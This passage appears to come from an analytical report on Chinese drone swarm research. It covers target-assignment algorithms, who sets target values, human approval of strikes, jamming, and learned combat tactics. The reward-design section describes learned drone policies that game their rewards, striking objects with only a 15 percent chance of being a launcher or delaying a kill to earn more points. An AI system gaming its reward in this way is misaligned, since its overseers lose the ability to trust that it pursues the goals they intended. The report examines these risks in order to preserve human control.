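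|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 7.25 | 13.25 |
| 2 and 1 | **5.5** | 8.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 6.5 | **8** |
| 0 and 3 | 10.75 | 11.5 |

Raising the second target's value moves one drone to it from the first, although nothing on the battlefield has changed. Whoever sets the values therefore directs the attack, even if a computer assigns every drone.

The best split also depends on the estimate of p. If engineers put the chance of success against the first target at 0.9, one drone would be enough for it, and the other two should go to the second target, even if that target were worth only 6.

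To keep the swarm away from a target, an officer needs a constraint, a rule that excludes an assignment whatever its score, because lowering the target's value may not be enough. An officer worried about a school near the second target might lower that target's value from 6 to 2. With three drones, the best plan then sends all of them to the first target, but with four it sends one to the second, because a fourth drone would achieve even less against the first.

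When a swarm has too few drones to attack every target, assigning them also means choosing which targets to attack. In the hills example, an officer might approve all nine objects labeled "launcher" when only five drones carry explosives. The values would then determine which objects the swarm attacks. If the crane truck had a high value, it would be among the first to be assigned a drone.

### Finding an assignment

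A person can check four ways of assigning drones to targets by hand, but if 40 drones differ in position and payload, and each can attack any one of nine targets, there are about 10³⁸ possible assignments. *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods for finding a good assignment by whether a control center does the calculation or the drones share it.

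In central optimization, one computer receives the target values, the chances of success and the constraints, and searches for the best possible assignment of drones to targets. It can often rule out many assignments together. In the example with values of 10 and 6, any plan that sends nothing to the first target leaves at least 10, so once the computer has found a plan that leaves 5.5, it can discard all such plans. Bi and colleagues say that these methods burden the control center and that random or changing conditions are hard to represent with them.

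Animal-inspired search takes the same input but finds a good assignment that may not be the best possible. Particle swarm optimization, which is inspired by flocks, works much like the first stage of pigeon-inspired route planning, except that each candidate is a complete assignment instead of a route. It returns the best assignment found. *Multi-missile Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Algorithm Based on Particle Swarm Optimization* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to air defense, scoring each plan on the missiles it uses and the chance of interception. *A Two-Stage Multi-UAV Task Allocation Approach Based on Graph Theory* (2025), by NUDT researchers, uses a method inspired by the immune system instead.

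Bi and colleagues note that such searches give partly random results. Two runs could produce different plans from the same orders, so an investigator who reran the software after a bad strike might not reproduce the plan that led to it.

An auction spreads the calculation among the drones. Each drone needs the target list, the values and its own chances of success, and it bids the amount by which it would reduce the surviving value. In the example, all three drones first bid 5 for the target worth 10, and one wins. A second drone there would reduce the surviving value by only 2.5, compared with 3 at the other target, so the remaining two bid for the other target. The last drone then joins the first target, where it adds a reduction of 2.5 instead of 1.5. The auction again sends two drones to the first target and one to the other, without any drone having to compare all four possible splits.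 In *Decentralized algorithms for weapon-target assignment in swarming combat system*, Zhao, Wang and Kong of the Beijing Institute of Technology redesigned an auction to account for how damage accumulates when several weapons attack one target.

Consensus bidding has no auctioneer. Each drone sends its neighbors the highest bid it has received for each target and which drone made it. This resembles the averaging rule for agreeing on a heading, except that the drones keep the highest number instead of the average. If drones A and C can communicate only through B, A's bid reaches C one round after it reaches B, and until then A and C may head for the same target. The output is the same kind of list as before, but every drone holds a copy.

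In a game theory approach, each drone has a payoff for each choice, and the goal is a stable result, in which no drone can do better by changing only its own choice. Several Chinese papers use a public goods game, in which players who contribute nothing still share the benefit. Suppose a target takes two munitions to destroy, destroying it adds 2 to the payoff of each of three drones, and releasing a munition subtracts 1 from the payoff of the drone that releases it. If two drones release, neither gains by holding back, because the attack would fail, and the third gains nothing by joining. Two drones can therefore attack without an order naming them. But all three holding back is also stable, because one munition would achieve nothing, so designers also need a rule that gets the drones to cooperate.

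In *Ammunition deployment of UAV swarm based on multi-strategy public goods game*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that drones cooperate more when they can choose from several strategies than when they have only one. They also found that changing the threshold, in effect how much cooperation a success requires, controlled how much the drones cooperated. In the small example, raising the threshold from two munitions to three could bring the third drone into the attack. A person could thus increase the force a swarm uses by changing one number, without giving any drone an order.

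Other games include the enemy as a player. *A game theoretic model and a double oracle algorithm* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that starts with a few plans for each side and keeps adding each side's best reply to the other until neither has a better one. The resulting plan should be harder to exploit than one that assumes a passive enemy, if the designers have guessed the enemy's options correctly.

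### Nine drones around three targets

Hu Bin of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and his co-authors, one of them from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, studied what they call "hunting," in which drones surround a target. They describe it as a way to seize important enemy personnel or suppress important enemy targets. Their simulation in *Multi-target assignment hunting strategy of UAV swarm* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) has nine drones and three targets.

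The method first puts each drone in a group with its nearest target. Every target needs at least three drones, so if a group has fewer, the method adds the nearest drone from another group. A drone can't return to a group it has left, so it can't switch back and forth forever. Within each group, one drone takes the closest point on a circle around the target, and the software matches the others to the remaining points so that the last drone arrives as early as possible.

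The new method was tested against the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to pair items from two lists with the lowest total distance, time or other measure. The three groups finished in 2.41, 2.05 and 1.59 of the paper's time units with the new method, and in 2.47, 2.24 and 1.59 with the Hungarian algorithm. The second group finished about 8 percent sooner, and the third saw no gain. The hunt ends when the slowest group finishes, so the new method shortened it by about 2 percent. The test used a single starting arrangement.

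A much faster match was also possible for the first group. The published coordinates reproduce both of its times, 2.41 and 2.47, but a different match of drones to points takes only 1.65. The method misses it because it gives one drone the closest point before considering the others, when giving that point to a drone farther away would have shortened the group's time. An officer who saw only the phrase "shortest time" would have no reason to suspect that a faster match existed.

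A more recent study, *Weapon-target assignment for unmanned aerial vehicles* (2025), uses a public goods game. It reports 17.18 percent higher expected utility than NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, and 25 percent less time to reach a stable result in what it calls a large-scale scenario. The game-based approach also outperformed two other search methods, one modeled on gray wolves. "Utility" is the total payoff under rules that the designers chose, so higher utility doesn't show that those rules gave high payoffs for the right targets.

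Neither study covers what happens when a new target appears. Li Xiangmin and colleagues (2020), from the Naval Aviation University and a PLA unit, extended consensus bidding to handle sudden tasks. They compared three responses: fitting the new task into the existing assignments, canceling all assignments and bidding again, and reopening only some.

The table records what these studies say about the human role. The last row, included for comparison, is an Australian paper, *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

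| Study | Source of the targets and values | New targets in flight | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The researchers fix three positions and set no values | No | None |
| *Weapon-target assignment for unmanned aerial vehicles* | The abstract names no source | Not mentioned in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Li Xiangmin and colleagues | The abstract names no source for the new tasks | Yes | None in the abstract |
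| Mammadov and colleagues | All drones share a list of targets and values, whose source the problem statement leaves open | Not part of the problem statement | None among the stated inputs |

### Who sets the values

Several recent Chinese papers have software calculate each target's value instead of having an officer enter it. *An Unmanned Cluster Collaborative Strike Allocation Algorithm Considering Target Attributes* (Ding, Zhang and Wang, 2025) presents this as an improvement on models that rely on empirical assessments, which usually means someone's experience. Its method, entropy-weighted TOPSIS, scores each target by how close it comes to an ideal target on several attributes, and gives more weight to attributes on which the targets differ more.

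This takes some arbitrary judgment out of the values, but it can produce odd priorities. If all nine objects in the hills had the same estimated missile range but different speeds, range would have no effect on the values and speed would have a large one, even though a commander might care far more about range. People still influence the result by choosing the attributes and deciding whether a high speed makes a target more or less valuable, but an engineer may have made those choices years before the attack.

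Liu, Yang and He (2024) and their colleagues at the PLA's Naval University of Engineering give people a more direct influence. The method in their paper, *Multi-UAV Cooperative Air Combat Target Assignment Method Based on VNS-IBPSO*, calculates how threatening each enemy drone is from sensor data and "decision-maker preferences." In this kind of method, a person expresses preferences by comparing attributes in pairs, for example by judging distance to be three times as important as speed. The software turns these judgments into weights, so the person influences every ranking, possibly without having seen any of the targets.

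Some designs give little weight to the commander's priorities. *A Task Allocation Cooperative Execution Method for Resource-Constrained UAVs in Complex Scenarios* (2026) sets a task's priority by its average distance and its chance of success. This is a sensible way to save batteries, but in an attack it would favor targets that are close and easy to hit. It could therefore rank a parked crane truck above a launcher that keeps moving.

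In *Dynamic allocation and cooperative guidance method for multiple flight vehicles*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combine a model that evaluates targets with a greedy method, which takes the best available pairing of aircraft and target at each step. They present this as an efficient way to match large groups of aircraft to many targets as the situation changes. If the model updates the targets' values during the flight, the swarm's priorities can drift from those an officer approved. An officer could prevent this by fixing the values at launch, but the swarm would then respond less well to what it finds.

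### Whether the missing approval step means anything

The simplest explanation for the missing approval step is that assignment papers cover only how to match drones with targets. The Australian paper by Mammadov and colleagues describes a system that uses target values and weapon data to make assignments without a central command node. It supports this explanation because it lists no human approval either, and nobody would take that omission as a statement of Australian policy. Hu and colleagues' simulation ends with the drones in a circle, before any decision to use force.

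An approval step is also easy to add when the software assigns targets only once. An officer can approve either the targets beforehand or the full plan afterwards. The mathematics is the same either way, so a paper can explain it fully without mentioning the officer.

Narrow scope is a weaker explanation when the swarm reassigns drones in flight. *Dynamic task assignment for multi-UAV system in pursuit-evasion game* (Wu, Yu and Ma, 2026) extends consensus bidding so that drones can switch targets during a chase. If an officer had to approve each new pairing and took ten seconds, the target might turn again before the answer arrived. A simulation without that delay would overstate how well the supervised system performs. Li Xiangmin and colleagues included payload limits and the times when a task is possible because these affect the result, as a wait for approval would.

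The delay matters much less if an officer approves each target rather than each pairing of drone and target. Once an officer has approved an attack on a particular launcher, the drones can swap roles repeatedly without further approval. Only a new target would need a new decision. A swarm could then use almost any of the published methods and still leave the choice of targets to a person. But the papers would have to distinguish between an officer adding a target and the swarm adding one itself, because "new task" can mean either.

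Some designs are for situations in which the officer may be out of reach. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* has combat units form their own groups and bid for tasks when the command structure may be disrupted. The groups bid first, then the units within each group. Because the method is meant to cope with the loss of a commander, it may assign tasks without approval from anyone outside the algorithm. The units could still be carrying out tasks that a commander approved earlier, but the method would then need a rule for anything they discover afterwards.

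## Jamming as the case for swarms that work without a link

An enemy can jam a swarm's radio links by transmitting noise so strong that receivers can't pick out the signal, so the swarm may have to work without its commanders. This is a practical reason to give drones more autonomy, but people can easily stretch it to justify letting drones choose their own targets.

### Three links

The operator's link carries orders to the drones and pictures back. Without it, the drones can keep flying and exchanging messages, but nobody can approve a strike or call one off. The link can also fail in only one direction, because jamming affects receivers. A jammer near the drones may drown out an officer's orders, while the officer is far enough away to still receive the drones' pictures. The officer could then see the swarm preparing to attack a target but be unable to stop it.

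The links between drones carry positions, target reports and bids for tasks. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a Chinese survey, says that swarms perform better because they share data over a network that changes as they fly. Without these links, the drones lose most of their ability to coordinate. Several may attack the same launcher, and no other drone takes over the search area of one that crashes. If the software requires two drones to agree on a target's label before a strike, isolated drones have to hold fire or ignore the requirement.

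Satellite navigation gives each drone its position. A drone that loses the signal can estimate its position from its own movements, but the errors add up. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone will be 200 meters off after 20 kilometers. This affects human control because officers often give permission for a particular area. A drone 200 meters off could strike outside that area while its software places it inside. An enemy can also transmit false navigation signals, which may be worse because the drone doesn't detect the error.

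The operator's link is usually easier to jam than the links between drones. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a signal from a station 30 kilometers away arrives a million times weaker than one from an equally powerful transmitter 30 meters away. A ground station can make up for some of this with more power and a better antenna. Even so, drones that fly close together may still be able to communicate after losing their operator. (Under water, where radio barely travels, vessels can lose contact without any enemy jamming.)

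### From jamming to choosing targets

The argument has four steps:

1. An able enemy will jam the operator's link.
2. A swarm that waits for orders will then fail.
3. So the swarm must be able to finish its task alone.
4. So it must be able to choose its targets alone.

The claim about jamming is well supported, since Chinese authors also recommend jamming enemy swarms. CNA describes a May 2024 article in a Chinese electronics journal that divides the defense by distance. When the swarm is 200 to 50 kilometers from its target, the defenders jam or deceive both the operator's link and the links between drones. They jam the swarm's communications again in the last five kilometers. Other Chinese articles in CNA's survey also list ground control stations and relay stations as targets for physical attack, and a better radio would not restore the operator's link if the operator's station were destroyed.

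Zhang Yan and Wang Le argue that if an enemy breaks the link between a centralized swarm and its ground command center, the whole swarm loses its ability to fight. Their example is a 2018 attack on a Russian air base in Syria by 13 fixed-wing drones, which they classify as a centralized swarm. The Russians captured six and shot down seven, using electronic warfare and gunfire or missiles. Zhang and Wang don't say which link the Russians attacked. More autonomy might have saved some of the six captured drones, but it would not by itself have protected the seven that were shot down.

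Waiting also does less harm in some missions than in others. If jamming lasts ten minutes, a drone with fuel for an hour loses a sixth of its flying time. A swarm looking for launchers can often wait that long, but one defending a ship against missiles can't.

Zhang and Wang's answer to jamming is a distributed swarm. They expect swarms with collective intelligence to complete a loop of reconnaissance, countermeasures, strike and assessment. They don't list approval as a step, but a slogan this short could easily omit it. Another answer is a better link. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found Chinese companies offering technology against false navigation signals and a data link with a range of 100 kilometers, which it considers unusual for civilian use.

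A swarm that has to finish its task alone doesn't necessarily have to choose targets alone. Its task may be to search the hills and bring back pictures. If the task is to attack, the designers still have several options for what the drones do once they lose contact.

| After losing the officer, the drones | The crane truck | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Is safe | The mission, unless the drones can try again |
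| Circle and wait | Is safe while they wait | Fuel, time and perhaps some drones |
| Keep searching but only observe | Is safe, and an officer can correct its label later | Any strike during the jamming |
| Strike only launchers approved before the loss | Is safe unless the software mistakes it for one of them | Launchers found after the loss |
| Strike anything labeled "launcher" | Is at risk | None of the strikes above, but more mistaken ones |

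The swarm chooses its own targets only in the last row. A defender of the argument could reply that the other options are too weak against mobile launchers. A launcher can leave its approved position in minutes, and if drones may only observe while they are out of contact, the enemy can protect its launchers by leaving the jammer on. This objection is serious because requiring human approval leads to more missed strikes under jamming, and a commander might approve strikes on a whole class of targets to avoid that. But that commander would be judging missed strikes to be worse than mistaken ones, and another commander facing the same jamming could decide differently.

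A swarm that chooses its own targets depends more on its sensors, which defenders also plan to fool. The May 2024 article recommends using smoke to confuse the drones' sensors in the last five kilometers, along with false targets that resemble real ones in infrared and on radar. An officer might recognize a dummy launcher in a picture from a drone, but the drone can't send the picture when the link is down.

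### What Chinese swarms are said to do under jamming

Chinese claims about swarms under jamming mostly concern movement and search. Li Jiafu, who would require a person to intervene for strikes with a human on the loop, claims that swarms need only a small window of spectrum. The claim is about communication in general and doesn't single out search, movement or strike. If Li is right, the case for dropping human approval is weaker, because an officer's answer can be very short and might fit in that window.

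Suppose the remaining window carries 1,000 bits a second. An approval or refusal for one numbered target, with a code to prove that it is genuine, might take 200 bits, or a fifth of a second. A 50-kilobyte picture of the target would take nearly seven minutes, so the officer could send a refusal almost instantly but would wait much longer for the information needed to decide. Sending only a small picture of the suspected launcher, at five kilobytes, would cut the wait to 40 seconds. An order to stop the whole attack wouldn't need a picture.

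NUDT's claim is about movement and search. According to NDTV, the drones in Xiang Xiaojia's interference test used an "autonomous anti-jamming algorithm" to keep planning their routes and carrying out "swarm coverage searches," in which they cover a whole area together. Xiang's account doesn't mention strikes.

Xiang also doesn't say which links the testers jammed, or how strongly. This makes the result hard to judge, because a coverage search can be one of the easier tasks to continue without communication. If planners divide the hills into 40 strips before launch, each drone can search its own strip without receiving any messages, as long as it knows where it is. The test would be harder if the drones also had to detect that one of them had crashed and divide its strip among themselves.

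*Deployment and Networking Methods of UAV Swarm in Jamming Environments* (2022), by Han, Liu and colleagues at NUDT and the PLA's Army Engineering University, studies how drones move and collect data under jamming. It uses two kinds of game-theory model. In one, a congestion game, a position becomes less attractive as more drones crowd into it. To collect more data and avoid the jamming, each drone adjusts its position after limited exchanges with its neighbors.

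For example, six drones might choose between two areas, one with 12 units of data and one with six, with the drones in each area sharing its data equally. Four drones in the first area and two in the second get three units each, so none would collect more by moving. If a jammer then halves what the drones can collect in the first area, the four there get 1.5 units each. One of them moves to the second area, and all six now get two. The swarm has responded to the jamming without an order and without selecting a target.

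In the second game, the drones form smaller communication networks and regroup as the jamming changes, much as drones in other Chinese work form coalitions to divide up tasks. Han and colleagues prove that their games have stable outcomes and report that their methods outperformed traditional ones in simulation. They don't mention strikes in their abstract.

CETC's engineers make the broadest claim, quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal." The engineers don't say what the mission is, so this claim, unlike the others here, could easily include a strike. "Zero signal" is also unclear. It may mean only that the drones have lost the operator's signal. If they couldn't exchange messages either, they could act together only by following a plan made beforehand or by watching one another.

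The institute thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone sector add some credibility to CETC's. That support is weak because those are also claims, not test results. In a September 2026 article, CETC's own research institute claimed this kind of resilience only for swarms of identical drones.

### When drones can't reach one another

Chinese authors who study how to defeat swarms are much less impressed by swarms' ability to work without links. In a 2023 artillery journal, Zhang Pengfei and colleagues wrote that a swarm with blocked communications is "limited or even useless." CNA also cites a Chinese small-arms magazine that considers electromagnetic guns the most successful anti-drone weapons in the war in Ukraine. According to the magazine, Russia's REX-1 can suppress the American, Russian, Chinese and European satellite navigation systems and interfere with mobile communications.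 A drone near such a weapon couldn't restore its navigation by switching to another of these systems.

A distributed swarm doesn't need a ground center to coordinate it, but its drones still need links to each other. Zhang Yan and Wang Le's solution therefore replaces one vulnerable link with many, and whether that is enough depends on how many of them the enemy can jam.

Liu, He and colleagues (2019) tested this on a simulated enemy swarm in *A Mechanism for Identifying and Suppressing the Emergent Flocking Behaviors*. The lead author was at the PLA's Army Engineering University. In the scenario, a terrorist group launches dozens of drones from 100 kilometers away at a military site whose exact position it already knows. The drones flock by exchanging positions and speeds with their neighbors, and the defenders jam those exchanges.

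In two runs, the jamming had a 50 or 75 percent chance of success, and the drones that escaped it formed a new, stable swarm. Liu and colleagues explain that the network is highly redundant, so a single failure doesn't immediately stop the swarm from working. Their result addresses the worry that interference with one drone could bring down the whole network, at least for swarms with this much redundancy.

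The effect of jamming depended heavily on when it began. When it began after five seconds, before the drones had formed a flock, they never settled on a common direction. Their alignment stayed at about 0.13, on a scale where 1 means that all drones are flying the same way. When jamming began after 55 seconds, the formation held because the drones already had the same heading and speed. But they could no longer share information, so each had to fight alone, and together they couldn't overwhelm the target's defenses.

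Because the jamming came late, the case is better evidence that jamming is "limited" than that it is "useless." It also shows that drones can continue an attack without choosing a target. The terrorist group picked the site before launch, so the drones still had a destination after the jamming stopped them from coordinating.

### The default after losing contact

Liu and colleagues' simulation includes two defaults for drones that lose contact. In the 50 and 75 percent runs, drones jammed for a long time returned to the point where their mission began. In the run with late jamming, the researchers assumed that the drones would continue toward the target area. These are assumptions about an enemy's drones, so they are not evidence of a PLA rule, but they show that PLA researchers knew of both options and that either is easy to model.

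The accounts of China's own swarms are less specific. Xiang's drones continue to search, and CETC's complete an unnamed mission. Neither account specifies what a drone may attack after losing its operator, or whether it has to stop attacking. The PLA may well have such a rule and keep it secret, since an enemy who knew it could exploit it. If drones always turned back, for example, the enemy could end every attack by jamming the link.

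To follow any default, a drone also needs a way to recognize that the link has failed. Suppose a station sends a signal to each of 40 drones every second, and a drone treats the link as lost after missing five signals in a row. If jamming blocks half the signals at random, on average one or two drones will treat the link as lost at any moment, although half the signals still arrive. If it blocks three-quarters, nine or ten will, but raising the limit from five missed signals to ten would cut that number to about two.

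This matters a great deal if a drone gains wider permission to attack when it loses the link. The engineer who set the limit at five would then have helped determine how many drones may attack the crane truck. The drones may also have lost contact because they flew behind a ridge or because their own side's jammers were too close. Either can affect a drone's receiver in much the same way as enemy action.

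Before launch, an officer can limit the damage by giving the drones' permission to strike an expiry time. Suppose jamming begins at 10:00 and the launcher crews surrender at 10:05. The officer can't order the drones to stop, but if their permission expires five minutes after the last contact, each drone can stop attacking by its own clock. In the published accounts, neither Xiang nor the CETC engineers mention such a limit.

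## Learned tactics and combat between swarms

Engineers have to settle most of the drones' tactics before takeoff because a fight between two swarms could end within seconds, while an officer's permission to strike can last five minutes. Some Chinese researchers write the tactics as rules, often based on animal behavior, and others have software learn them by trial and error in a simulator.

### Learning by reward

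In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents, here one for each drone, learn together from the results of their actions. At each step of a simulated fight, an agent observes something, such as the direction of the nearest enemy, and takes an action, such as turning left or firing. The simulator then gives it a reward, a number calculated by the designers' rules. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, selects an action based on what the agent observes. At first the agent acts almost at random, but over many thousands of fights the training program adjusts the policy to favor actions that tended to earn higher rewards.

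Teamwork makes it hard to tell which actions deserve the reward. Suppose drone A lures an enemy away from its group and drone B destroys it. If only B gets the reward, A doesn't learn to lure enemies away. If the whole team gets it, drone C, which was flying in circles, is rewarded as much as A.

The usual remedy is to train centrally and act locally. During training, an additional network, the critic, receives the positions of every drone on both sides and predicts how much reward the team will still earn. Suppose it predicts 4 points, drone A then turns left, and the team earns 9. That is 5 more than predicted, so the program makes a left turn more likely in similar situations. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each drone acts on its own sensor data and any messages it receives.

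This method suits a swarm that may lose its communication links, but each drone in flight has less information than the critic had during training. Drone A may have learned to turn away from an enemy because a teammate was usually behind the next ridge to cover it. If the enemy has shot that teammate down and A hasn't received that information, A will still turn away.

### What the reward leaves out

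Suppose a designer gives a drone 10 points for destroying an enemy launcher, subtracts 1 for losing a drone, and sets no penalty for hitting the wrong object. The drones are loitering munitions, which are destroyed when they strike, so every strike loses 1 point. If q is the chance that an object is a launcher, and strikes never miss, a strike scores 10q − 1 on average, which is above zero whenever q is above 10 percent. Unless a better target is likely to appear later, the drone will learn to attack an object with a 15 percent chance of being a launcher, even though 85 percent of such attacks would hit the wrong object.

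The designer can correct this by subtracting W points for hitting the wrong object. A strike then gains points on average only if q is greater than (1 + W) ÷ (10 + W).

| Penalty for the wrong object (W) | Chance of a real launcher above which a strike pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 92% |

If the policy treats the recognition software's score as a probability, the crane truck, scored at 70 percent, is at risk with a penalty of 0 or 10 but safe with a penalty of 50. Choosing 50 means deciding that one wrong strike cancels out the value of five kills. That decision weighs a bystander's life against military gains, and a programmer may make it while adjusting numbers to get the training to work.

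A penalty for hitting crane trucks also has no effect if the simulator contains none. The drones never lose the points, so they learn the same policy as they would without the penalty. This matters for the Chinese research because most of it sets one side against another. In *Autonomous Decision Making for UAV Cooperative Pursuit-Evasion Game with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2024) train drones with several roles for a pursuit-evasion game, in which everything in the air is normally either a pursuer or an evader.

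An officer can't check for this by reading the policy, because the network's numbers aren't labeled with rules such as "attack above 55 percent." Engineers could test for it by putting crane trucks in the simulator and counting how many the drones hit. They could also add a rule outside the policy that blocks strikes on any object an officer hasn't approved. The drones could still use learned tactics to approach and attack approved targets. They would need to train with that rule in force, or they might learn tactics that depend on strikes the rule would block.

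### How Chinese researchers train larger swarms

Learning gets harder as the swarm grows. If each drone can choose among six actions, five drones have 7,776 possible combinations at each step, and 50 drones have about 10³⁹.

In *A bio inspired decision making method of UAV swarm* (2023), Wang Yingxun and other researchers at Beihang University divided the swarm into small groups, as some predators do when hunting, so that a policy trained for one group could be used in a large swarm. They also limited the drones to six types of action abstracted from group hunting. They added dense rewards, which drones earn along the way and not only for winning, because an untrained policy that almost never wins would otherwise get almost no information about how to improve.

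Dense rewards can train a drone to behave in ways its designers didn't intend. In a hypothetical case, a drone earns 0.1 points for each second it stays behind an enemy and 10 points for a kill. If it follows the enemy for two minutes before firing, it earns 22 points, compared with 10 for firing at once, so it will learn to delay the kill.

*Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV Based on Dynamic Target Assignment* (2025) comes from the Air Force Engineering University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a PLA unit. It combines target assignment with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper layer typically makes a broad choice, such as which enemy to chase, and a lower layer works out how to fly. This split suits human control because an officer could approve the choice of enemy before the lower layer acts on it. After that, the lower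 layer could still react within a fraction of a second.

In May 2026, a team led by Zhang Dong of Northwestern Polytechnical University, working with Xidian University, published a swarm combat algorithm called HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning) in China's leading aeronautics journal. According to HK01's *China Develops "Total Wipeout" Algorithm for Drone Swarm Combat*, simulated fixed-wing drones achieved a 96 percent success rate and destroyed 100 percent of their targets, even with a severely limited communication range. HK01 doesn't explain how a mission could fail when every target was destroyed. Success may also have required meeting a time limit or a limit on losses.

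The algorithm represents the battlefield as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Friendly drones, areas to search and enemy targets are different types of point, and the meaning of a line depends on what it joins. A line from a drone to an enemy marks a threat, and a line to a friendly drone marks a chance to cooperate. The team says it can train the algorithm in a small scenario and use it in a larger one, with more drones, without retraining. Each drone also stores the last known positions of friends and enemies, so it can continue after losing contact.

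In this design the software selects the targets. Each drone first decides whether to search or strike and what to strike, then how many munitions to use. But as HK01 describes the method, every object comes with a label for what it really is. If the simulator supplies those labels, the drones never have to tell a launcher from a crane truck, and the 100 percent figure measures how well they destroy known enemy targets.

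### Hawks against pigeons

The best-known Chinese result in combat between swarms reached foreign readers in January 2026 through a Wall Street Journal article, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes*. According to the summary in Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, engineers led by Duan Haibin of Beihang studied how hawks select prey and had defending drones pick out the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. The attacking drones tried to evade them in ways modeled on pigeons. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

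The test was a simulation, as the summary of Ekonomim's *An Autonomous Drone Swarm Display from China* makes clear. The closest match is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), from Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory, although its abstract doesn't mention 5.3 seconds. In that paper, attackers try to reach a target and defenders try to intercept them. Each drone makes its own decisions, and the researchers use a fairly detailed model of how the aircraft move. They use the time an interception takes to calculate the defenders' "victory zone," the positions from which the defenders can win.

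Three assumptions limit what the result can show. The researchers wrote both sides' behavior, basing the attackers' on how pigeons fly home in a group, whereas a real attacker would study the defenders and adapt. The paper also counts "captures," which in games like this usually means getting within a set distance. If the 5.3-second test used the same measure, the simulation didn't need to include a weapon that could jam or miss. Two groups closing at 100 meters a second would cover only 530 meters in 5.3 seconds, so the drones either started close together or flew very fast.

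The abstract doesn't mention learning either, so a journalist may have used "trained" loosely to describe rules that engineers wrote. Duan's group has used written rules and game theory for this problem for years. Beihang University's patent *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), on which Duan is the first inventor, includes an example in which 50 blue drones search for and attack a base while 50 red drones defend it. The engineers ran the example in MATLAB, a common mathematics program, on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory.

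The method in that patent chooses tactics with a payoff matrix, a table of how well each side does for every pair of choices. In a matrix invented for illustration, each number is the defenders' chance of saving the base.

| | Attackers rush | Attackers scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders guard | 80% | 40% |
| Defenders chase | 30% | 70% |

If the defenders always guard the base, the attackers will learn to scatter, and the base will survive only 40 percent of the time. If the defenders choose between guarding and chasing at random, with equal odds, the base will survive 55 percent of the time whatever the attackers do. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and the patent's method calculates one for each side.

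A mixed strategy deliberately makes the swarm unpredictable to its own commander as well as to the enemy. The commander can know the odds of each tactic and can rule out a tactic beforehand, but can't know which one the swarm will use next. This is tolerable when the swarm is choosing between guarding a base and chasing the drones attacking it. It would be much less tolerable if the swarm could also choose to attack the vehicles that launched those drones, because there may be people there.

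The group's later work uses other kinds of games. *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (2024) divides the drones into groups and has each side continuously adjust its movements to the other's. It proves that the game has a stable solution, called a saddle point.

Researchers at NUDT also studied combat between swarms without using machine learning. *A Swarm Confrontation Method Based on Lanchester Law and Nash Equilibrium* (2022) covers how a swarm should allocate its forces. Under Lanchester's square law, 100 drones that fight two groups of 50 equally capable drones, one after the other, should have about 87 left after the first fight and 71 after the second. If they fought all 100 at once, neither side would have an advantage. A swarm therefore benefits greatly from staying together and attacking while the enemy is divided, and a commander could direct whole groups to do this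 without approving every attack.

Engineers can also combine written rules with learning. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, describes using reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters of rules based on animal behavior. For a flock, the software might learn how strongly each drone should keep its distance, match its neighbors' movement and stay with the group. Engineers could then inspect three numbers, which is far easier than inspecting a neural network.

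Inbox.lv also reports that Chinese arms companies and military-linked institutions have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022. About 60 were published in the United States over the same period, and at least ten of those came from Chinese organizations. These counts are good evidence of how much Chinese researchers are working on the subject, or at least of how much they are filing patents on it, but they are little evidence of whether their drones would win.

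### Why a simulated win may not carry over

A policy can exploit any pattern in its simulator, including patterns that don't exist in the real world. Suppose the simulated enemy always breaks left when a missile approaches. The drones learn to aim left and win 90 percent of their simulated fights. If a real enemy breaks right half the time, and the drones win only 20 percent of the fights in which it does, their overall win rate falls to 55 percent. The original test would not have revealed this weakness, because the simulated enemy never broke right.

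In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) train simulated aircraft in progressively harder fights. They combine MAPPO, a common learning method, with an evolutionary algorithm. MAPPO limits how much one round of training can change the way an aircraft chooses its actions. The evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the most successful. In simulated fights between aircraft too far apart to see each other, their method had a higher win rate than MAPPO and other methods.

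A Chinese patent application, *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure*, instead proposes software that predicts the enemy's behavior during the fight. According to the application, earlier research on games between groups of drones did not model the enemy's strategy explicitly. Both approaches should help against an enemy who resembles those in training, but they help little if the enemy does something the engineers did not think to simulate.

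Simulated drones may also receive perfect position data, while real ones have sensors that lag or break. DroneXL's *China drone swarm hunts through jamming* (2026) calls HG-STR's perfect score "noise" and lists weather, deception, damaged sensors and civilians among the things that would lower it. The article takes the goal more seriously than the score, since software that keeps working without a link would weaken jamming, one of the cheapest defenses against drones. Even as a measure of performance in the simulator, a perfect score is weak evidence unless it comes from many runs. With 100 successes in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

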